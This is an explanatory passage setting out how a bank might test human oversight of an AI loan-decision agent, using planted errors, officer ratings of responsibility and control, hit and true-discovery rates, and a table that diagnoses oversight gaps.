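Suppose a bank wants to compare two designs. In one, the agent advises an officer on every application. In the other, it decides routine applications itself, and the officer can reverse its decisions until the end of the day. Each officer tries both designs in random order on old applications that experts have already judged, so the test can't harm real applicants.

1. **Plant errors.** For each design, the agent makes 12 known mistakes in 120 applications, such as overlooking a second payslip. The officers know that it can be wrong, but not where.
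2. **Record what happens.** The bank logs the agent's output, which documents the officer opened, how long she took, how many applications were waiting, and what she changed and why.
3. **Ask about particular decisions.** Before the officer learns which decisions were correct, she sees two that she made herself and two that the agent made. If the agent only advises, the bank uses two cases in which she followed its advice instead. For each decision, she rates whether it is hers to explain, whether it is hers to put right if it was wrong, and whether she could have changed it.
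4. **Test her power.** The officer reverses a few decisions, and the bank checks whether the outcome changes in time.
5. **Ask about missed errors.** An interviewer finds out whether she lacked time, didn't see the relevant document, trusted the agent or thought that somebody else was checking.
6. **Follow up a month later.** The officer answers the same questions again. The bank also gives her a mock complaint about one of the agent's decisions and observes whether she investigates it, corrects it and reports the cause. It then plants a few new errors, because people may check less once the work becomes routine.

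The bank should keep the ratings separate. If it averaged them, an officer who felt fully responsible but powerless could get the same score as one who felt powerful but not responsible. It should also ask each officer to rate her own responsibility and the agent's on separate scales, rather than divide the responsibility between them with a slider, as in the loan studies.

Two rates from the focus group paper help analyse the interventions. The hit rate is the share of the agent's errors that the officer corrects. The true discovery rate is the share of her interventions that were necessary. If she corrects nine of the 12 errors and also overrules six correct decisions, her hit rate is 75% and her true discovery rate is 60%. The bank needs both, because needless interventions can deny a creditworthy applicant a loan.

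Twelve errors are too few to judge one officer. If she catches nine, her long-run catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 95%, so the bank should compare the designs across many officers. The test may also overstate the share of errors officers would catch in practice under both designs, since officers who see an error in one of every ten applications will probably stay more alert than those whose agent is rarely wrong.

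The bank can then look for combinations of results that suggest a particular problem.

| Feels responsible for the agent's decisions | Can change them in time | Corrects planted errors | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Rarely | Blame without power |
| No | Yes | Rarely | Power without felt responsibility |
| Yes | Yes | Rarely | Too little time, information or skill, or too much trust in the agent |
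| No | Yes | Usually | She may not follow up on mistakes that emerge later |
| Yes | Yes | Usually | None that the test can detect |

An officer has blame without power if she thinks she is responsible for explaining the agent's decisions, but her corrections have no effect or come too late. Her answers about control show whether she knows she lacks power. If she wrongly believes she can change the decisions, she is unlikely to ask for the power she needs, so the bank has to find the problem in the records. It should then give her enough time and authority to correct the agent, or make someone who already has both answerable for the agent's decisions.

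An officer may have the time and power to reverse the agent's decisions but not feel responsible for them. Such an officer misses errors, blames the agent for them, and does nothing about the complaint. She may say in the interview that she thought the head of credit was checking those decisions, in which case clarifying her role might be enough. If she knew that checking them was her job, reminding her probably won't help much. The bank could instead have her make some of those decisions herself, then repeat the test with new errors.
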